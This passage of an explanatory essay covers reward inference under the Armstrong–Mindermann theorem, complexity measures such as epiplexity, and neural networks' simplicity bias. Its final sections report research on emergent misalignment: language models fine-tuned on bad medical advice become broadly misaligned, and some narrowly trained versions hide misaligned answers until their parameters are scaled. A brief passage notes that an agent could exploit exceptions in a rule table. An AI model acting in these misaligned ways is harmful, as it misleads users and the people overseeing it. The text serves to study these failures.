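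The modified planner gives the same output as the original for every reward function, so as a mathematical function it is still the greedy planner. But when given R_π, it runs the policy only once. A similar shortcut works for the anti-greedy pair.

This proof is a sketch and assumes access to source code. Without that access, KT may exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs when there are many actions. It still can't exclude the indifferent pair, so a simplicity test can't single out the true pair.

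Limiting the complexity of only one part of the pair doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we can divide the states into two groups by a simple rule, then use the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other. This spreads the complexity between planner and reward in whatever proportion is required.

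They suspect that similar tricks work for many other measures of complexity, but don't prove it. In a note on Armstrong's forum post about the same result, an editor also cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. The editor considers the argument suggestive, but not conclusive, for the methods machine learning engineers use to favour simple models.

### Negation under depth and sophistication

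Double negation gives a direct argument about both logical depth and sophistication, though neither appears in the paper. Let x be a string that describes a planner-reward pair, with the planner written as a program and the reward as a table of numbers. Let y describe the pair's negative. A k-bit converter can turn x into y by flipping the sign of every number in the table and adding an instruction to the planner that flips the sign of its input. The same converter turns y back into x if it removes that instruction when it is already there. Both conversions are fast.

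Suppose a program prints x quickly and is at most c bits longer than the shortest program for x. Running the converter afterwards prints y. The combined program is k bits longer than the program for x, and the shortest program for y can be up to k bits shorter than the shortest one for x. The combined program is therefore within c + 2k bits of the shortest program for y, which gives

depth_{c+2k}(y) ≤ depth_c(x) + the time needed for the conversion.

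For sophistication, we add the converter to the model instead and leave the data unchanged. The new model still halts on every input, so

soph_{c+2k}(y) ≤ soph_c(x) + k.

Both inequalities also hold with x and y swapped. Effective complexity behaves similarly, because relabelling all the strings in a distribution doesn't change its entropy and adds only about k bits to its description. More generally, any measure that changes little under short, fast and reversible edits gives a reward and its opposite nearly the same score, provided each is paired with its matching planner.

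The change in the significance level is a gap in this argument. If k is 30 bits (an invented figure), the inequalities compare a score at level 100 with one at level 160. In *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2013) construct strings for which raising the level by one bit, at the right place, changes the depth from incomputable to computable. Antunes and colleagues proved that sophistication is similarly unstable. At a fixed level, a pair and its negative could therefore have very different scores.

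A difference between the scores of a pair and its negative wouldn't make either measure useful for finding preferences, because it would come from which descriptions happened to fall just inside the limit, which has nothing to do with what the person wants. Coarse sophistication removes most of this difference by adding the significance level c to the score and taking the smallest value of soph_c(x) + c over all c. The two scores can then differ by at most 3k, or 90 bits here.

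A measure could separate the two pairs by treating success and failure differently. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter suggested requiring the planner to be much better than chance at earning its reward. This excludes the anti-greedy pair, but the greedy pair passes perfectly because, under it, every mistake counts as a success. The commenter also wanted the reward to be simple, then noticed that this tends to select simple goals that are useful for many purposes rather than what the person ultimately wants. Another participant asked what would happen if people's actions were making a terrible future more likely. An observer who assumed that people are good at getting what they want would conclude that they wanted that future.

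### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's reward or planner that observations can't establish. They compare the need for these assumptions to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people must already share many of these assumptions. Otherwise, people wouldn't regularly agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

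It is easy to overlook that two rewards can be exact opposites in a given situation and still lead to the same action. For example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards.

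We would normally find out whether Alice wants money or Bob's affection by watching her in other situations, such as when she sees Bob's cards or talks to a close friend. *Figuring out what Alice wants* points out that this works only because we assume Alice is like other people. An agent could want Bob's affection and still act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would, though it would not be recognisably human. The post therefore describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

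Asking Alice what she wants has the same limitation, because her answer is also behaviour. A statement like "I'd be exercising if I were more rational" is useful evidence only if we assume that people usually mean such statements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the theorem as one reason demonstrations generally can't identify rewards robustly, and contrasts demonstrations with interactive feedback. Feedback can supply much more information, but we still have to assume how it relates to what people want.

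Evidence about how a brain works can reveal more about a person's preferences than behaviour alone, which is all the theorem covers. Armstrong and Mindermann give two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but their code suggests different goals. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could provide similar evidence about people, because scans partly show how a brain handles particular concepts and images.

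To read the code, we have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" really represents a chance of winning. The parts of a brain have no labels, so someone has to work out what they represent. Even complete knowledge of a program may not be enough. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a different button. The switch might override what the agent wants, free it from a constraint, or change its tastes. We can't determine which from the program, even though we know everything about how the agent works.

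A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised a related problem with using people's models of one another. When you think about a friend's wishes, your brain represents them, but they aren't your wishes. A method that looks for representations of good and bad outcomes needs a further rule to tell your wishes from your friend's. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to say they could not collect the necessary data within ten years. The post's author agreed that extracting people's assumptions was no easier than extracting their preferences, but thought it was possible.

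*Humans interpreting humans* proposes an assumption that is easier to state, that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other person. Under this assumption, our judgement that the grid operator has grown careless would count as evidence about what she wants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), in Armstrong's later research agenda an AI does most of the inference, but people build in the assumptions, the definitions and a method for combining preferences.

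Other researchers restrict the planner directly. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who makes mistakes at first and improves with practice. They assume either that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time or that their choices approach noisy rationality. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that other guarantees are impossible. Under such assumptions, early mistakes no longer look like preferences. But the assumptions don't hold for the grid operator, who never learns to respond to alarms. An observer who relied on them anyway would conclude that she wants to ignore alarms.

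### Specifications that people write themselves

Simplicity can still help to choose among written specifications. When engineers write a rule for the power grid, they state which outcomes are good, so no one has to infer this from the behavior of an unknown planner. The 100 arbitrary exceptions in G still add 1,475 bits to the natural rule N, and the theorem gives no reason to ignore that extra length.

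Negation has a simple counterpart here, which is to reverse every verdict in N. The reversed table has almost the same length, running time and division into structure and noise, so none of the measures can distinguish it from N, although anyone who knows the right verdict on a single case can.

The theorem becomes relevant again if the written rule is "do what the engineers want". The rule is short and may say exactly what its writers mean, but an agent following it has to infer what the engineers want from what they say and do.

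## Computable stand-ins and what trained networks treat as simple

Engineers can't compute most of the scores discussed so far, but they can train a neural network on a set of verdicts and measure how quickly it learns them and how well it predicts them by the end of training. They can use these measurements to estimate how much structure a dataset contains for a learner with limited computing power, and to test whether neural networks learn natural rules more easily than gerrymandered ones.

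### Epiplexity

In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of structure that limits the observer's computation. Its name is short for "epistemic complexity". Like effective complexity, it uses a two-part description whose model is a probability distribution. A program P qualifies as a model only if, within a time limit T, it can both draw a random sample and return the probability of any given string. For data X, let P* be the qualifying program that minimises

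|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over the datasets that could have occurred. The length |P*| is the epiplexity S_T(X), which is the structural part of the information. The other term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which is the random part.

A record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes the uniform distribution. A repeating pattern has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity differs most from the older measures on the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Such a string has low Kolmogorov and Levin complexity, because a short, fast program containing the key can print it. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the key is random and the observer has only polynomial time, the string's time-bounded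 entropy is nearly its full length and its epiplexity is nearly constant.

They also show that adding a time limit to sophistication would not work, because the same clocked program would still serve as the model for every string. Epiplexity excludes that program by requiring the model to return probabilities quickly.

### Estimating structure from a training run

The definition still requires a search over programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They encode the training run that produced a network rather than count its parameters, because a large network trained on little data contains little information.

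In the simpler of their two methods, prequential coding, the network predicts each new example before training on it. The loss on an example is log₂ 1/p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. The epiplexity estimate is the total amount by which these losses exceed the final loss.

Suppose a network learns verdicts on the power grid from the twenty facts. At first it gives each verdict a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit per case. If the loss on N's verdicts falls in a straight line to almost zero over 100,000 cases (an invented figure), the area is about 50,000 bits. If the loss on P's verdicts falls the same way over 5,000 cases, the area is about 2,500 bits. On random verdicts the loss never falls, so the area is zero. A measure of structure should rank the three sets of verdicts in this order. But 50,000 bits is 25 times the length of N's shortest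 program, because the area also depends on how efficiently the network learns.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that prequential coding isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not give an upper bound on the network's description length, and it doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. Their second method, requential coding, trains a student network on examples that a teacher network generates. Recording each example takes few bits if the student's predictions are close to the teacher's. This gives an explicit program for the student, with a known running time, but usually takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. The two methods rank datasets similarly, although the prequential estimates are typically several times larger.

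*Requential Coding* (2026) is more critical of the first method. It reports that randomness in the data inflates the prequential code so much that random strings, images and text get similar scores. Subtracting the final loss is meant to remove the contribution of that randomness, but a small error in the final loss, multiplied by billions of examples, can be much larger than the structural part.

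*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies prequential coding to labelled examples, which is the closest match to a verdict table. It retrains a network from scratch on exponentially growing blocks of examples, because retraining after every label would take too long.

### What the experiments found

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on rows of cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. Rules 15, 30 and 54 have equally short programs, but their results differed. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, and the networks learned it almost at once, so both parts of the information were small. Rule 30 looks random, and the networks made no progress, which gave maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, recognisable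 shapes move along the row and collide. The loss fell slowly for a long time, and the epiplexity was high.

More computation can also reduce the structure that a learner needs. In a longer version of the task with rule 54, the team let some networks write out intermediate rows. Below a certain computing budget, the best networks predicted the final row directly and had to learn more and more about the shapes. Above that budget, networks that wrote out the steps did better, and the epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because they had learned the short rule.

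The estimates for natural data came from networks of up to 160 million parameters. Among datasets of 5 billion tokens (small units of data) each, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels.

Finzi and colleagues hope that epiplexity can help people choose training data, since the structure a network learns from the data might help it on other tasks. They trained networks on chess games written with the final board either first or last. When the board came first, the network had to work out how the game got there. This order had more epiplexity, and networks trained on it were better at judging which side was ahead, but equally good at chess puzzles.

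Later results on epiplexity are mixed. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) uses small programs to generate training data. Across these programs, more epiplexity went with better prediction of Wikipedia text after further training (a rank correlation of −0.64 with the error measure), whereas the final loss on the generated data was uninformative. But epiplexity ranked programs less reliably within a single search for better ones. In two of three searches, a program from the fifth round had more epiplexity than the final program, but the final program led to better predictions. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) challenges the claim that a score from the first round of training can explain later performance, since one dataset may score higher and still be worse for a particular task. Its score only resembles epiplexity, so the result counts against practical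 estimates of epiplexity more than against its definition.

Finzi and colleagues themselves stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whatever that structure contains. Sophistication had the same limitation.

Designers also can't easily add the measure to a training objective. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that training would need a signal for each batch that takes little compute to calculate, and that neither method naturally provides one.

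### Exceptions that depend on a secret key

A rule with a short description can still be very hard to learn, as pseudorandom exceptions show. Suppose someone alters N by reversing about one verdict in 1,000. A pseudorandom rule chooses which ones, taking the case and a 128-bit key as input. Without the key, its choices look random.

The altered table has about 1,049 exceptions, ten times as many as G. If the code for the pseudorandom rule takes 1,000 bits (an invented figure), the table has a program of 2,000 + 1,000 + 128 = 3,128 bits, which is shorter than G's 3,475. If the pseudorandom rule takes 1,024 steps per case, the running time doubles to 2^31 steps, which adds one bit to Levin complexity.

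A learner that knows N but not the key can do no better than give every case a 0.1% chance of being an exception. The entropy of such a chance is

0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0114 bits,

so the exceptions add about 2^20 × 0.0114 ≈ 12,000 bits over the whole table. For comparison, the last column of the table below is for the same number of exceptions chosen by a real lottery.

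| Measure, in bits | N | N with keyed exceptions | N with lottery exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | 2,000 | 3,128 | about 14,000 |
| Levin complexity | 2,030 | 3,159 | about 14,030 |
| Description by a learner that knows N but has no key | 2,000 | about 14,000 | about 14,000 |

The difficulty is finding the key, not running the finished program, which is fast once the key is known. Networks learn by making small changes that improve their predictions, but with a well-designed pseudorandom rule, even a key with 127 of its 128 bits right predicts the exceptions no better than a random guess. Trying all 2^128 keys would take far too long.

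Finzi and colleagues observed something similar on a small scale. They ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, hid up to five of the starting cells, and trained networks to predict the result. The computation the networks needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as we would expect if the networks tried every combination of the hidden cells' values.

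The formal definition of epiplexity doesn't fully capture this difficulty. If the data are one fixed table, the best program can contain the key. The structural part is then 3,128 bits and the random part is zero, so the exceptions count as structure. The theorem about pseudorandom generators avoids this by assuming a random key. The data could then be any of a vast number of tables, and no single short, fast program predicts them all. Under that assumption, about 2,000 bits are structure and 12,000 are noise. Training a network on the fixed table is much like the random-key case, because the network has no feasible way to find the key. In a footnote, Finzi and colleagues suggest restricting the programs to those a given training procedure can reach. A test of value specifications would need this restriction.

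The learner's failure can be useful. If the engineers train a network on half the cases and it learns N, it will get about 524 of the remaining cases wrong, and those errors will identify exceptions. A large number of errors is the same warning sign as a large data part in a two-part description, but engineers can estimate it without finding the shortest program.

However, the network must learn N very accurately. If it gets one ordinary case in 1,000 wrong, its errors look much like the keyed exceptions. G's 100 exceptions add only 0.0014 bits per case to the loss, and the single loophole in L adds 0.00002. No ordinary training run would reveal a difference that small. But an agent that searches the table can use the exceptions without predicting them.

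### Do networks prefer simple rules?

We can understand a network's bias toward some rules by setting its parameters at random. Suppose the parameters take 10,000 bits to store, and computing one rule requires particular values for 2,000 of those bits and leaves the rest free. A random setting then computes that rule with probability 2^−2,000. A rule that needs 3,475 fixed bits is 2^1,475 times less likely. This would be the same bias as in algorithmic probability, with a network in place of a universal computer.

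Nobody has shown that real networks follow program length this closely, but there is a good deal of evidence that they have some preference of this kind. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) state the strong version in the title of their paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The earlier *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) concludes that ordinary training picks rules at nearly the same rates as random settings that fit the data would.

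Mingard and colleagues also explain that a network's preference for simple rules improves predictions only if the true rule is simple in the same sense, and that it probably hurts when the data are closer to random. The preference makes the network less likely to treat G's exceptions as a pattern, which helps if they came from a lottery. But if they came from the engineers' promises to particular hospitals, the network will tend to overlook those promises.

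The preference also favours the proxy P until there is enough evidence against it. As before, let P and N disagree on 1% of cases. Correcting P's errors takes about 0.081 bits per case, and N's program is 1,800 bits longer, so N gives the shorter total description only after about 1,800 / 0.081 ≈ 22,000 randomly chosen cases. With fewer cases, P plus a list of corrections is shorter, so a learner that follows description length will stay close to P. Ordinary cases, in which P and N agree, provide no evidence against P.

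### Narrow and general misalignment

Experiments on language models test the preference more directly by comparing a general rule with one that applies only in a single domain. Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a small set of examples. If those examples are harmful and come from one domain, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, the model can behave badly on unrelated topics too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the discovery was published had not expected it.

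In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why models don't learn only the narrow behaviour. Their post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes fine-tuning a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice written by GPT-4o. (A companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.) The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. A version of the work appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference.

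The team first tried to confine the behaviour to medicine by adding good advice from other domains. The model still became generally misaligned when only one sixth of the advice was bad. When one thirteenth was bad, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training objective. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the medical examples as parallel ones in other domains, such as finance. The penalty measured how far the fine-tuned model's predictions on these rewritten examples departed from the original chat model's (the KL divergence between the two). With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

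The team compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a steering vector, which is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and two adapters, one small and one larger, which are sets of extra parameters. In each form, they rescaled the learned parameters and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one, typically with smaller parameters, which the post calls greater efficiency.

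To test stability, the team mixed noise into the learned parameters. If x is the solution and y is noise at right angles to it, the altered solution is √(1 − ε²) x + εy, where ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions turned into general ones. With a weaker penalty, some solutions only looked narrow, as the models gave no misaligned answers at first but did when the team scaled up the learned parameters.

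These results support part of the original hope. The narrow model follows the chat model's usual rule with an exception for medicine, while the general model behaves badly everywhere. The general model is also simpler by program length. If a program already gives good advice, reversing its judgements takes a few bits, but reversing them only in medicine takes a few more to specify which questions are medical. The experiment suggests that the exception also makes the rule more complex for a real network.

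But the simpler rule was the bad one, because the training examples contained errors in one domain and the model's preference for a general rule spread them to all the others. On the power grid, suppose someone mislabelled a few hundred cases by approving disabled sensors during maintenance. A network trained on those cases might learn to approve disabled sensors at any time. A preference for general rules can therefore make systematic errors worse, even though it helps remove scattered random ones.

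A commenter on the post could see why general misalignment might be simpler, but was surprised that it also did better on the medical examples. Another participant suggested that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question, and that such failures increase the loss sharply. For example, suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. If the narrow model gives it 55% in 99 cases out of 100 but only one in a million in the remaining case, its average loss is about 1.05 bits, despite doing better in the other 99. The first commenter doubted that a capable model would miss medical questions, and the post doesn't report a test of this explanation.

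The results also depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning. A chat model has been trained on a lot of text about good and bad characters, so "behave badly" may be close to a single concept it already has. This earlier training serves as the reference machine, and the narrow rule might be simpler for a model with a different training history. The post leaves open why language models represent misalignment so broadly and efficiently.

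General misalignment is also not always a stable result of this kind of fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. With answer lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Answer length has nothing to do with whether advice is good, so an engineer judging a specification by how easily it is learned would first have to rule out superficial differences like this one.
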